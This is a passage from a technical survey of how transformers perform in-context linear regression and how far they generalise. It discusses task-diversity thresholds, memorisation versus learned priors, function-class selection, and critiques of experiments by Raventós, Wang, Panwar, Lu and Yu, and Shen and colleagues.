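For standard Gaussian inputs, this is n/(n + 1 + d) in every direction. Zhang and colleagues point out that when input variance differs between directions, a plain step with a single step size multiplies each component of w by the variance in that direction, an error that longer prompts don't remove. They also proved that gradient training reaches the one-layer optimum from a suitable random start, even though the training problem is not convex. For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues showed that some settings at which the training gradient vanishes correspond to L steps in L layers, but nobody has shown in general that these are the best settings.

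*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that deep transformers use a second-order method rather than gradient descent. Such a method also uses the curvature of the error, so it needs far fewer steps. The dispute matters little here because both methods are general procedures for regression.

### Tasks that fill every dimension

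The best argument for the general-procedure view is that networks don't need shared low-dimensional structure to succeed on unseen tasks. This argument holds whichever algorithm the network runs. In nearly all of the experiments above, the weight vectors came from a standard Gaussian over all d dimensions. The task covariance was the identity, so there was no shared subspace to store, but the networks still solved new tasks.

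This seems right for prompts with about d examples or more. With fewer examples, Garg and colleagues' network only matched least squares, which leaves part of w undetermined. The claim about "almost any task" also holds for these networks partly because their training had already covered every direction, as it had for Zhang and colleagues' model.

### Raventós and colleagues' threshold

The 10,000-task result is odd because the network learns regression when it could lower its training error by memorising the weight vectors it meets repeatedly. Memorising them would help because the Bayes-optimal predictor for a finite list of weight vectors is a weighted average of the list.

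Raventós and colleagues varied the number of training tasks T up to 2²⁰, about a million, and checked which predictor the trained network resembled. They drew the T weight vectors from a standard Gaussian with d = 8, used up to 16 examples per prompt, and trained an 8-layer GPT-2-style network on 128 million prompts. Every prompt had new inputs and new noise, so only the weight vectors recurred.

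| Number of training tasks | Behaviour on training tasks | Behaviour on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 2⁶ (64) | Close to the list predictor | Far worse than ridge regression |
| Between 2⁶ and 2¹⁴ | Between the two predictors | Better than the list predictor, worse than ridge regression |
| Above roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ | Close to ridge regression, although the list predictor has lower error | Close to ridge regression |

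They put the threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks because the effect of further training reverses there. Training on more prompts from the same tasks made the network less like ridge regression just below the threshold but more like it above, where the network's training error was therefore higher than it could have been. With 2¹⁵ tasks, each weight vector appeared about 3,900 times, so the network had plenty of opportunity to learn the list.

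Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the network had memorised the list of training tasks approximately. They compared it with a predictor that replaced each task on the list with a small Gaussian around it, using the width that worked best on new tasks, and the network still did better. The threshold also rose only roughly in proportion to the dimension, from about 2¹⁴ at d = 8 to 2¹⁶ at d = 32, whereas the number of remembered examples needed to cover the space of weight vectors grows exponentially with d.

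The threshold depends on the network and its training as well as on the tasks. A smaller, four-layer network had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training, also lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. Both findings suggest that a network generalises partly because memorising is difficult.

### Is the threshold permanent?

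Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned that suggestion into a formula. They treat a trained network as a weighted mixture of the list predictor and the general one, with log-odds in favour of the list of

γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much better the list fits the training data, and ΔK is how much more complex the list is. Compressing the code and data that each predictor needs gives an estimate of its complexity. The list predictor has to store T weight vectors, so ΔK grows with T, while ridge regression needs the same few lines of code however many tasks there are. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. If training goes on long enough, the better fit outweighs the added complexity and the network memorises. With three fitted constants, the formula reproduced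 the outputs of transformers on regression with an average R² of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match.

This account requires no threshold, only a delay before memorisation that grows faster than T. Wurgaft and colleagues report a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues claim that further training above the threshold only helps. However, Wurgaft and colleagues show the drift in a different problem, estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. Raventós and colleagues trained small regression networks for two million steps without seeing a reversal. Wurgaft and colleagues also allow that the delay could become infinite once the list of tasks is so long that the two predictors hardly differ. It is still unknown whether regression has a true threshold or a very long delay, and the difference may not matter for any realistic training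 run.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) adds a complication from another toy problem, in which a set of rare tasks shared a tenth of the training data. Adding tasks to the set moved the network away from retrieving known tasks, but it also left less data for each. When the experimenters held the data per task constant, the network kept retrieving at every count they tried, up to 256 tasks. The change therefore came from having less data per task rather than from having more tasks. This fits Wurgaft and colleagues' account well. It fits Raventós and colleagues' less well, since above their threshold more data per task made the network generalise better. However, 256 tasks is so far below 2¹⁴ that the two results don't strictly conflict.

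Simpler models change over with far fewer training tasks. Letey reports that in one layer of linear attention with long prompts, the gap in error between seen and new tasks closes at T = d. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) studies tasks in which each label depends on a single projection of the input. Its theory puts the crossover at about 40 tasks for d = 24, and results from trained models match the prediction. These figures concern the gap in error between seen and new tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues' figure concerns the effect of more training, so they aren't directly comparable. A reversal during training can also occur without a memorised list of tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) gives an exact solution for the training of a single linear-attention layer. There too, the error on new tasks rises during training when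 tasks are few and falls steadily when they are many. Such a layer has no room for a list, so ordinary overfitting of its d(d + 1) relevant parameters must be enough to cause the rise.

The variety of training tasks also matters, separately from their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varies the two independently. Each task is defined by a weight vector, drawn from a range of directions whose width is an angle φ. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow range solved new tasks inside that range but failed outside it. Networks could solve tasks pointing almost directly away from the centre of the range only when φ reached about 120 degrees. Raising the dimension of the vectors increased the number of tasks required but did not change this angle. If training produces a general procedure, then, the training tasks must cover a wide range.

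### What the procedure contains

Defenders of the shared prior can reasonably reply that "one gradient step" and "a stored prior" describe the same layer. The gradient reading describes how the layer uses the matrix A, whose value is set by training. When the tasks vary equally in all directions, the formula for A gives Ahn and colleagues' step size, n/(n + 1 + d). When the tasks share a subspace and A is a scaled projection, the layer still takes one preconditioned gradient step.

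The preconditioner A sometimes contains little information about the tasks. Suppose the weight vectors have variance 1 in five directions and 0.01 in the other fifteen, with no noise. A layer optimised for prompts of 20 examples keeps about 4 per cent of the evidence in a weak direction, so it behaves almost as if the tasks varied in only five dimensions. A layer optimised for 10,000 examples keeps 95 per cent and is close to a general procedure. Only a direction with exactly zero variance is ignored at every prompt length. If the tasks vary in every dimension, the prior's influence on A therefore fades as prompts get longer, and the general-procedure view describes the layer better. The prior still accounts for most of A when prompts are short or the tasks are confined to a true subspace.

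Deeper networks show the same dependence on the training family. When Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise σ² and the variance τ² of the weights, the ridge penalty that best matched the network was always the Bayes-optimal one, σ²/τ². The network can't infer that ratio from a short prompt, so it must have learned it in training. Raventós and colleagues repeated their experiment with weights from a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than a Gaussian. Above the threshold, the network approached the optimal predictor for that distribution instead of ridge regression. It had generalised from the list of training tasks to the family they came from, and had learned that family's prior.

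Garg and colleagues trained a network on regression tasks whose weight vectors had only 3 non-zero entries out of 20, in random positions. With 10 examples, its error was 0.09, on a scale where predicting zero scores 1 and least squares scores 0.5. A general regression procedure would have stayed near 0.5, but the network used the sparsity that the tasks had in common. The tasks share no subspace, since any coordinate can be non-zero and the task covariance is a multiple of the identity. This supports the idea of a learned prior and counts against the narrower idea that the prior must be a subspace.

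Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to describe the learned procedure. With fewer than d examples, even least squares favors the shortest weight vector, so no "general procedure" without a prior exists in that case. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove a broader version of this point in *Context-Adaptive Inference*. With squared error, linear prediction and fixed features, explicitly adjusting a model's parameters for each context and letting a network adapt implicitly both amount to kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression on transformed inputs.

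The two views make different predictions about a network trained on a low-dimensional family, such as the flats. Given eight clean examples from a new city, a network that had learned only least squares would have a 60 per cent error, which a network that had stored the subspace could avoid. The general-procedure view can't explain why the second network would need only about r examples instead of about d, unless it counts knowledge of the family as part of the procedure. Given 40 clean examples of a task drawn from all twenty dimensions, least squares would do better than the stored subspace. Raventós and colleagues' main experiment can't distinguish between the two views, because its Gaussian tasks filled all eight dimensions. In that setting, ridge regression is both the best use of the family's prior and a general method of regression.

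## The view that transformers only select among kinds of task they were trained on

On a more sceptical view, a transformer learns certain kinds of task during training and uses the prompt only to select among them. When it seems to solve a new kind of task, it is actually using a similar kind it has already learned, or a blend of several.

This view comes from Bayesian accounts of in-context learning, in which the network assigns a probability to each task it might be facing and updates these probabilities with every example. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) give a recent version in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*. The error from confusing tasks shrinks like e^(−αn), where n is the number of examples and α depends on the wrong task that is hardest to tell from the right one. But a task with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the examples show, so the network can't select it.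 According to Tong and colleagues, if someone breaks such a task into familiar steps, the network can select each step in turn, although the errors of the steps add up.

### Mixtures of function classes

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni ran an early test of this view in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023). They trained a network of the same size as Garg and colleagues' on mixtures of function classes, which are families such as all linear functions or all cosine waves. In one mixture, half the prompts came from linear functions with 20 non-zero weights and half from linear functions with 2. Given 16 examples, the network did about as well on each class as a network trained on that class alone. On functions with about 4 non-zero weights, its predictions fell between those of the two single-class networks.

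Despite that result, a second experiment suggests that the network cannot combine classes freely. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a network on straight lines and cosine waves of a single input. It fitted either one well, but not a weighted sum of the two. Its predictions for the sum were reasonable when one part dominated and erratic when both mattered. The network also handled somewhat unusual frequencies but failed on those that almost never appeared in training.

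Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that one extra class of functions in training can change this result. They trained two networks on multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. One was also trained on multiples of sin 3x, and the other on sums of a sin x term and a sin 2x term. They then tested both on six kinds of sum that neither had been trained on, with 31 to 40 examples in the prompt. The network trained on sums had an average squared error of 0.0017, compared with 0.051 for the other.

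As weight vectors, the four basic classes are four perpendicular lines in a four-dimensional space, and every sum lies within their span. A single linear-attention layer given the four functions as inputs would store only their total covariance, so it could not distinguish the four lines from the space they span. The first network evidently learned something closer to the lines, as the selection view predicts. The second network is harder to explain on that view, because it learned to fit sums of sin 2x and cos 2x after training only on sums of sin x and sin 2x.

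### Fitting unfamiliar functions with familiar ones

In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked what a network does with a function it cannot learn. They trained three GPT-2 networks with d = 20, one on linear functions, one on weighted sums of squared inputs and one on small neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. They then tested each network on functions from the other two classes. As the prompt grew, each network's error approached that of a model from the class it was trained on, fitted to the same examples by gradient descent.

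The most convincing detail is that the error of the network trained on linear functions spiked on unfamiliar functions when the prompt held exactly 20 examples. Least squares has the same weakness, because with as many examples as unknowns it fits every label exactly, including the nonlinear part. A network that simply predicted zero would have no such spike.

Even a network trained on a million linear functions, far above Raventós and colleagues' threshold, failed on quadratic and ReLU functions. Wang and colleagues present this as a refutation of Raventós and colleagues, whose new tasks came from the same Gaussian as the training tasks. The result does show that training on many different linear functions teaches a network only linear functions. But a network that had learned least squares perfectly would also fit a linear function to quadratic data, with the same spike at 20 examples.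 The result is therefore as consistent with a general procedure for linear regression as it is with selection.

They also trained one network on all three classes and tested it on four new ones, such as cubic functions and sums of linear and quadratic terms. It did about as well on each as the best of the three specialists. They conclude that the network selects whichever trained class has the lowest error on the prompt. But the ReLU specialist was the best on all four, so the network never had to switch between classes to match the best specialist.

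For a finite list of weight vectors, that preference follows from Bayes' rule. Wang and colleagues state a theorem for clusters of weight vectors, but one of its assumptions, as written, requires the matrix x_i x_iᵀ to have no eigenvalue below 1. That matrix has rank one, so the assumption cannot hold when the input has more than one dimension. Their simulations with four clusters do show the preference.

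Another of their experiments explains an apparent success with new tasks. Networks trained to compute a linear function and then look up the matching label in the prompt could handle labels absent from training if they had trained on enough different labels. The same networks failed when the underlying function was quadratic, even if the right label was in the prompt.

### The Bayesian Prism experiments

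Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers on similar mixtures but argue that no separate selection step is needed. In their cleanest test, d = 10 and the weight vectors come from two families. The first weight is always 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine are standard Gaussian in both. The Bayes-optimal prediction is

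ŷ = β₁ŷ₁ + β₂ŷ₂

where ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the best predictions within each family, and β₁ and β₂ are the probabilities of the families given the prompt. Suppose that the first example has 1 as its first input, other inputs whose squares add up to 9, and the label 3. The first family predicts a label of 3 on average and the second −3, both with variance 9. The odds in favour of the first are therefore e^(36/18), or about 7.4 to 1, and the estimate of the first weight is 0.88 × 3 − 0.12 × 3, about 2.3. If the first family is the right one, further examples move the estimate towards 3, but there is no point at which the predictor chooses.

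To find the weights w that the transformer was using, Panwar and colleagues collected its predictions on 20 test inputs and solved for w. The result was almost identical to the Bayes-optimal estimate at every prompt length. This conflicts with the selection view mostly on mechanism, because a Bayes-optimal predictor for a mixture is still limited to that mixture. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) describes how transformers select the right rule internally as an open question.

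In another experiment, transformers did learn function classes outside their training mixture. Panwar and colleagues used functions built from products of two inputs, such as x₁x₂ or x₃². Ten inputs allow 55 such products, and each function class used 10 of them. They trained networks on between 10 and 5,000 of the roughly 29 billion possible classes and tested them on the rest. Networks trained on few classes did badly on new ones. With more training classes, they approached least squares on all 55 products and eventually Lasso, a regression method that favours solutions with few non-zero weights. By then they did equally well on trained and new classes, but they did worse on the trained classes than networks trained on fewer. If they had only been selecting among the trained classes, they would have kept the higher accuracy on those classes.

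They attribute this partly to task diversity and partly to the order in which networks learn. They followed networks through training on Raventós and colleagues' regression problem. With 2⁷ to 2¹¹ training tasks, the error on new tasks fell until it matched that of ridge regression, then rose again as the network fitted the training tasks. With 2¹² or more tasks, the error did not rise. They suggest that a bias towards simple solutions might be responsible.

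Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, make that suggestion precise for kernel machines, which perform regression on fixed nonlinear features of the whole prompt. As the training data grow, these models learn the predictor for a finite list of tasks piece by piece, starting with low-degree polynomials. The terms up to degree three come close to ridge regression. (The one-matrix formula for linear attention also has degree three, since it multiplies a query entry, an input entry and a label.) Those terms depend on the training tasks only through their mean and covariance, whereas the higher-degree terms use finer statistics that reveal the individual tasks. When Turnbull and Simon removed these finer statistics but kept the number of training tasks the same, transformers took much longer to memorise the tasks. They conclude that generalising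 is an underfitted form of memorising. If so, training tends towards selection, and success on new tasks depends on the network not fully memorising the training tasks.

The success with new products of inputs conflicts less with the earlier failures than it appears to. A given product is missing from one training class with probability 45/55, and from all 40 classes with probability about 0.0003. With 40 or more training classes, the new classes therefore almost certainly lie within the span of the training tasks, which also include the products in many combinations. By contrast, Yadlowsky and colleagues' network was trained on lines and waves only separately, and Wang and colleagues' quadratic functions lay outside the span of the linear ones.

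Lying within the span also helped in the experiment that drew training weight vectors from a limited range of directions. For this experiment, *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* compares the transformer with the Bayes-optimal predictor for that range. If the training vectors have unit length and lie within 120 degrees of a central direction, each has a component of at least −0.5 along that direction. A unit vector pointing the opposite way has a component of −1, which no average of the training vectors can reach, so selecting or blending them leaves a squared error of at least 0.25. The transformer did about as well in that opposite direction as inside the range.

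### A finite list and a continuous subspace

The selection view and the shared-prior view overlap, because choosing a point in a continuous subspace is also a form of selection. In both, training fixes the options and the prompt determines which one is used. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) distinguishes retrieving a trained weight vector from "true" in-context learning of a new one. By that standard, a network that has stored a subspace truly learns the new task, whereas Wang and colleagues would say that the network stays within its training distribution.

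A predictor that uses a finite list of tasks nevertheless makes different errors on new tasks from the same family than one that uses a subspace. Suppose every weight vector is a multiple of (2, −1) and the noise variance is 0.25. One predictor has a list of two training tasks, with multiples 1 and 2. The other allows any multiple, with a standard Gaussian prior on it. The new task has the multiple 1.4, and the prompt repeats the example (1, 1) → 1.4. The right answer for the query (3, 2) is 5.6.

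| Stored in training | Prediction after 1 example | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of two tasks | 5.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| The whole line | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

After one example, the list predictor can't yet distinguish its two tasks, so it averages them, and the average happens to match the new task. With more examples, it settles on the nearer task and its predictions get worse. Averaging can therefore look like generalisation on a short prompt, and testing on a longer prompt distinguishes the two.

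Lengthening the list reduces the error slowly. In r dimensions, the distance from a new task to the nearest of T listed ones shrinks roughly as T^(−1/r), so the squared error shrinks as T^(−2/r). Cutting the error to a quarter takes 32 times as many tasks when r = 5 and about a million times as many when r = 20. Garg and colleagues' figures follow this rule. Going from 10,000 listed vectors to 32 million in 20 dimensions should multiply the error by about 0.45, and the error fell from about 0.5 to about 0.2, a factor of about 0.4. A predictor that has stored the subspace doesn't have this lower limit on its error, because it can reach any point in the subspace.

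### Tests that separate the views

The example of coastal and inland cities, with its two perpendicular five-dimensional subspaces, can distinguish all three views. The questions are how many examples the network needs for a new coastal city, whether it can handle a city that is half coastal and half inland when training kept the two apart, and whether a long prompt lets it solve a task from outside both subspaces. The table gives the average error each view predicts with clean labels, as a share of the weight vector's squared length.

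| New task | Select a trained city | Select a kind of city, then solve within it | Solve within one ten-dimensional subspace | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal city, 8 examples | At least the gap to the nearest trained city | 0 | 20% | 60% |
| Half coastal, half inland, 12 examples | Above 0, however long the prompt | Above 0, however long the prompt | 0 | 40% |
| Any of the 20 directions, 40 examples | At least 50% | At least 50% | At least 50% | 0 |

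A defender of the shared-prior view could argue that the second account supports it as well as the third, since a pair of subspaces is also structure that the tasks share. A network may also move from one column to another during training. Panwar and colleagues' networks matched ridge regression, then moved back towards their list of training tasks.

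## Whether a trained transformer has learned the prior or only behaves as if it had

A deep network has no single matrix A to inspect, so claims about its prior have to be based on its answers, its activations or a closer look at its weights. Ahuja, Panwar and Goyal (2023), in *Transformers Can Learn To Solve Linear-Inverse Problems In-Context*, found that transformers can recover solutions from fewer measurements than unknowns when the problems have structure. Lu and Yu later tried to infer the prior itself from a trained network's answers.

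### Lu and Yu's experiment

Lu and Yu used d = 100 unknowns and n = 50 examples per prompt throughout. They drew the weight vectors from a Gaussian with mean w₀ and a covariance whose rank r they varied from 2 to 50. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 in most runs. They trained networks on 2,500 to 20,000 prompts, each with its own weight vector, and tested them on 1,000 new prompts from the same family.

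The last layer of Lu and Yu's network, which they call the inverse-regression layer, estimates w from the output of the earlier attention layers. The networks had 2 to 10 layers and roughly 12,000 to 52,000 parameters. Lu and Yu compared them with the oracle ridge estimator, ordinary ridge regression tuned separately on each prompt (per-prompt ridge), and two-stage ridge regression, their explicit procedure for pooling rough estimates from the training prompts into a prior mean and covariance.

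With r = 2, the network did better than the two-stage estimator and nearly as well as the oracle, while per-prompt ridge did much worse. The network's accuracy on new prompts depended on its depth and on the number of training prompts. With four layers and 2,500 training prompts, its error in w was 0.3 per cent of the length of w on the training prompts but 10 per cent on new ones. With 20,000 training prompts, the error was 0.7 per cent on both. A two-layer network trained on 20,000 prompts still had an error of 12 per cent on new ones.

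The next table gives the relative errors of their ten-layer networks on new prompts. The other two columns are calculated for weight vectors centred on zero, where the oracle's error is about σ/√(n − r − 1) and the shortest vector that fits the prompt misses half the squared length of w.

| r | Trained network | Oracle | Shortest vector that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40% | 0.15% | 71% |
| 5 | 0.22% | 0.15% | 71% |
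| 10 | 0.21% | 0.16% | 71% |
| 20 | 0.24% | 0.19% | 71% |

The network's errors are slightly larger than the oracle's, but tiny compared with those of a method without prior knowledge.

Lu and Yu also report that the error scales as the theory of the oracle predicts, in proportion to σ, √r and the square root of the inputs' condition number. (The condition number is the ratio of the inputs' largest variance in any direction to their smallest.) The evidence for this is mixed:

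- The error did grow roughly as √r, but so did the length of the weight vectors. Always predicting zero would show the same scaling. The sharp rise in every estimator's error as r approached 50 is more informative, because at that point even the true prior leaves as many unknowns as examples.
- Raising the noise from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, raised a four-layer network's error by a factor of 24. The network evidently makes some errors of its own that have nothing to do with noise, and these dominate when the noise is low.
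- Raising the condition number from 1 to 5 roughly doubled the error, close to the predicted factor of 2.2.
- Lu and Yu describe the error as depending on r/n, but they never varied n. They never varied d either, so the experiment doesn't test whether d drops out of the error.

### What the covariance of the answers can show

To recover the prior, Lu and Yu ran the network on many new prompts and took the mean and covariance of its estimates. The mean nearly equaled w₀. For r = 2, 5, 10 and 20, the covariance had r large eigenvalues followed by a sharp drop. They conclude that the transformer has learned the mean and covariance of the prior.

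The calculation relies on a general fact about optimal estimates. The spread of the true weight vectors equals the spread of the estimates plus the average uncertainty that remains after each prompt:

S = Cov(ŵ) + σ²C, where C = U E[(σ²Λ⁻¹ + UᵀXᵀXU)⁻¹] Uᵀ

The correction σ²C contains the true subspace U and the true covariance Λ, so Lu and Yu's calculation uses the answer it is meant to find. This hardly matters in practice, because with r = 2 and noise of 0.01, the correction adds about two millionths to eigenvalues of 1.

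A more serious problem is that any accurate estimator would pass this test. If ŵ is close to w on every prompt, the covariance of the estimates must be close to the covariance of the test tasks. Ordinary least squares stores nothing about the task family, but given 200 clean examples per prompt, it would also produce exactly r non-zero eigenvalues, because the structure in its estimates comes from the test tasks.

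Even a bad estimator that uses no prior knowledge can produce the drop in eigenvalues. When n = 50, d = 100 and r = 2, the shortest vectors that fit the prompts have a covariance with two eigenvalues of about 0.26 and 98 of about 0.005. The number of large eigenvalues matches r, although these estimates miss half of each weight vector's squared length.

The accuracy itself is the better evidence. If the shared subspace points in a random direction, an estimator that uses only the prompt can do no better than the shortest vector that fits the prompt, which has a relative error of 71 per cent. A network with an error below 1 per cent must therefore have information about the subspace in its parameters.

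This argument leaves open what form the information takes. With r = 2, it could almost be a list of the training vectors, because the 20,000 vectors lie so densely in two dimensions that the closest one would typically be within about 1 per cent of a new one. With r = 20, a list would be far too inaccurate. Garg and colleagues' figures imply that using the closest of 10,000 vectors in 20 dimensions would leave an error of about half the new vector's squared length, whereas Lu and Yu's network had an error of 0.24 per cent. The r = 20 result is therefore stronger evidence for a stored subspace than the r = 2 results, although the paper gives it less attention.

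### What selects the true weights

In the first version of the paper, the network outputs an estimate ŵ, and the training loss, unusually, compares ŵ·x_i with y_i on the same 50 examples the network has just seen. Garg and colleagues' loss instead scored predictions of labels the network had not yet seen.

With n below d, the weight vectors that fit the prompt perfectly all have the form

ŵ = X†y + (I − X†X)v

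where X†y is the shortest one and v can be any vector. The second term lies in the null space of X, the set of directions that no input in the prompt touches. The same difficulty arises in imaging, when researchers want to train a network to reconstruct images from incomplete measurements without ever seeing a complete image. *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* (2026) states the result in that setting: every reconstruction of this form minimises the loss, so the loss provides no information about the null space.

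One remedy is to use several measurement processes, which can provide the missing information if their null spaces differ (*Sensing Theorems for Unsupervised Learning in Linear Inverse Problems*, 2022). *Unsupervised Learning From Incomplete Measurements for Inverse Problems* (Tachella, 2022) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for this to work, in terms of the number of processes, the number of measurements from each and the dimension of the set of images.

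Lu and Yu's data have this kind of variety, since each prompt has new random inputs and therefore a new null space. Together, the training prompts contain plenty of information about the shared subspace. But the network could achieve a loss of exactly zero without using that information, by computing X†y from X and y separately for each prompt. The true weight vector has a slightly higher loss, because it doesn't fit the noise.

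With r = 2 and at least four layers, the networks' training loss settled near the noise level, close to the loss the true weight vectors would give, even though a lower loss was possible. As a fraction of the size of the labels, the training loss was between about 0.007 and 0.011, and the noise was about 0.007.

The most likely reason is that interpolation is too hard for such a small network. The speed of gradient descent gives a rough idea of the difficulty. Fitting all 50 labels means solving a system whose curvature differs between directions by a factor of about 34, so each step removes only 6 per cent of the remaining error in the slowest direction. Once the network has restricted w to the right two-dimensional subspace, the factor is about 2.3 and each step removes at least 60 per cent. After four steps in this subspace, about 2 per cent of the error remains, compared with 79 per cent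 for interpolation in all 100 dimensions.

If this explanation is right, the network learned the subspace partly because it wasn't powerful enough to do without it. A much deeper network trained on the same loss might interpolate instead and estimate w less well. Lu and Yu's results show no sign of this between 6 and 10 layers. Lu and Yu also found that larger r generally required deeper or wider networks, which fits the explanation, since restricting w to 20 dimensions leaves a harder problem than restricting it to two. Scoring the estimate on a few examples withheld from the prompt would remove the doubt, because interpolation does badly on those.

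### The two-stage baseline

Lu and Yu cite the fact that the network outperforms two-stage ridge regression as evidence that it learns both the prior and regularization. But their two-stage estimator appears to contain an error.

Its first stage takes the shortest least-squares solution for each training prompt. A lemma in the paper's appendix states that the mean of these solutions approaches w₀ and that their covariance approaches S plus a noise term. The proof writes each solution as the true weight vector plus noise. That is correct when n is at least d and the inputs span the whole space. With n below d, the solution is

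ŵ = Pw + noise

where P is the projection onto the span of the prompt's inputs. For inputs with equal variance in every direction, P averages to n/d times the identity. The mean of the solutions therefore approaches (n/d)w₀, which here is half of w₀.

For example, if the true weight vector is (2, −1) and each prompt has one example, the shortest weight vector that fits that example is the projection of (2, −1) onto the line through the origin and the example's input. If inputs are spread evenly over all directions, these projections average to (1, −0.5), so using more prompts doesn't make the average approach (2, −1).

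The covariance is wrong too. With d = 100, n = 50 and r = 2, the large eigenvalues come out at about a quarter of their true size. The small ones, which the method treats as noise, come out at about 0.005, but the true noise variance is 0.0001.

How much this matters depends on w₀. If w₀ is zero, the effect is small, because the leading eigenvectors still point along the shared subspace and, with so little noise, the exact size of the penalty hardly affects the answer. The method would still do slightly worse than the network, since sampling error with 20,000 prompts would tilt the estimated subspace by about 1 per cent. If w₀ is large and lies mostly outside the subspace, the estimator starts from the wrong point and can't correct the error by moving within the subspace.

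So the comparison shows only that the network beats a flawed procedure for estimating the prior, not that end-to-end training beats explicit estimation in general. A fair baseline would at least multiply the estimated mean by d/n. A better one would use the standard statistical method of alternating between estimating each prompt's weights under the current prior and re-estimating the prior from those weights. Such a baseline might well match the network.

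The main conclusion survives, because the 71 per cent limit for methods without prior knowledge doesn't depend on the two-stage estimator.

### Attention scores and ideal kernels

Shen and colleagues instead examined the network's attention scores. If the network has learned during training which directions matter, these scores should resemble the kernel K adapted to the shared subspace more than a kernel that treats all directions alike.

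They tested this on two families of tasks with d = 5, r = 2 and n = 16, training on 50,000 tasks from each. The first family consisted of linear functions whose weight vectors lay in a fixed plane. The second was a multi-index family, in which each task was a random polynomial of the same two projections of the input. They trained a two-layer linear transformer on the linear family and a four-layer network with softmax in its last layer on the polynomials. The relative errors on new tasks were 2 per cent and 8 per cent, respectively. For each test prompt, they computed the correlation between the last layer's 16 attention scores and each of four kernels.

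| Kernel | Linear tasks | Multi-index tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, shared directions only | 0.66 ± 0.26 | 0.51 ± 0.24 |
| Linear, all directions | 0.41 ± 0.23 | 0.33 ± 0.19 |
| Gaussian, shared directions only | 0.64 ± 0.24 | 0.76 ± 0.11 |
| Gaussian, all directions | 0.44 ± 0.24 | 0.39 ± 0.24 |

The Gaussian kernels give most weight to the examples closest to the query. The ± figures are standard deviations, and they are large.

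In both families, the kernels restricted to the shared directions match the scores better. For the linear tasks, the size of the gap also makes sense. If a network attended only to the two shared directions, its scores would still correlate with the all-directions kernel because the two kernels overlap. For inputs spread evenly around zero, that overlap is a correlation of roughly √(2/5), or 0.63. Multiplying 0.66 by 0.63 gives 0.42, very close to the observed 0.41. (The inputs in the experiment weren't centred on zero, so this is only a rough check.)

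The linear result is weak evidence about the algorithm, though. The scores correlate almost as well with a Gaussian kernel as with the linear one, and the two kernels correspond to different regression methods. The average correlation of 0.66 accounts for less than half the variation in the scores, and in about 9 per cent of 5,000 prompts the correlation with the supposedly correct kernel was negative or zero. The multi-index result is clearer, because the correct kernel stands out from the others and its correlation was positive in all 5,000 prompts.

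The linear experiment also has 16 examples for five unknowns. Ordinary least squares would solve these tasks without a stored subspace, so the network's accuracy isn't evidence of one here, although it is in Lu and Yu's experiment. The only evidence is the attention scores. Still, the network seems to have favoured the shared directions even though it didn't need to.

Attention scores are also an indirect measure of the weight that the network gives to the original label y_i, because earlier layers have altered the columns by the time the last layer weights them. A better measure would be how much the prediction changes when y_i is changed slightly. For an ideal estimator of this kind, the change in the prediction divided by the change in y_i equals K(x, x_i).

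### Building a solution and training one

Shen and colleagues also prove that transformers can implement the ideal kernels. For multi-index tasks, they choose the weights so that the early layers compute Uᵀ(x − x_i) and its squared length for every example. The last layer's softmax turns these squared lengths into Gaussian weights, which the layer uses to average the labels. For linear tasks, a two-layer linear transformer with a single attention head approximates the ideal estimator, with an extra error that shrinks as n grows.

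These constructions have U written into the weights by hand. They show that a transformer can represent and use the shared subspace, but not that it learns the subspace in training. The networks in the experiments were also too small to run the constructions as written. The constructions need columns with 2d + 6 entries, or 16 when d = 5, and the trained networks had 8. The multi-index construction also needs 16 attention heads per layer for a 16-example prompt, and the trained network had one.

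Shen and colleagues' bounds on the error for new tasks apply to a trained network, but an idealised one with the lowest possible training loss. They acknowledge they don't show that gradient-based training finds their constructions. Reaching the lowest loss also wouldn't prove that the network had used one of them, since another solution might fit equally well.

*Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* has the same gap. It measures the complexity of a task family by how many small balls are needed to cover it, then constructs a transformer that exploits low complexity. The paper also claims that training encodes the family's shared geometry in the parameters, but the construction does not support this.

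Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, analysed theoretically how training affects a simpler model, the one-matrix formula from linear attention, trained by gradient descent on a classification loss. In each task, every input comes from one of two Gaussian clouds, centred at μ and −μ, and its label identifies the cloud. The centres have length R and lie in an r-dimensional subspace shared across tasks.

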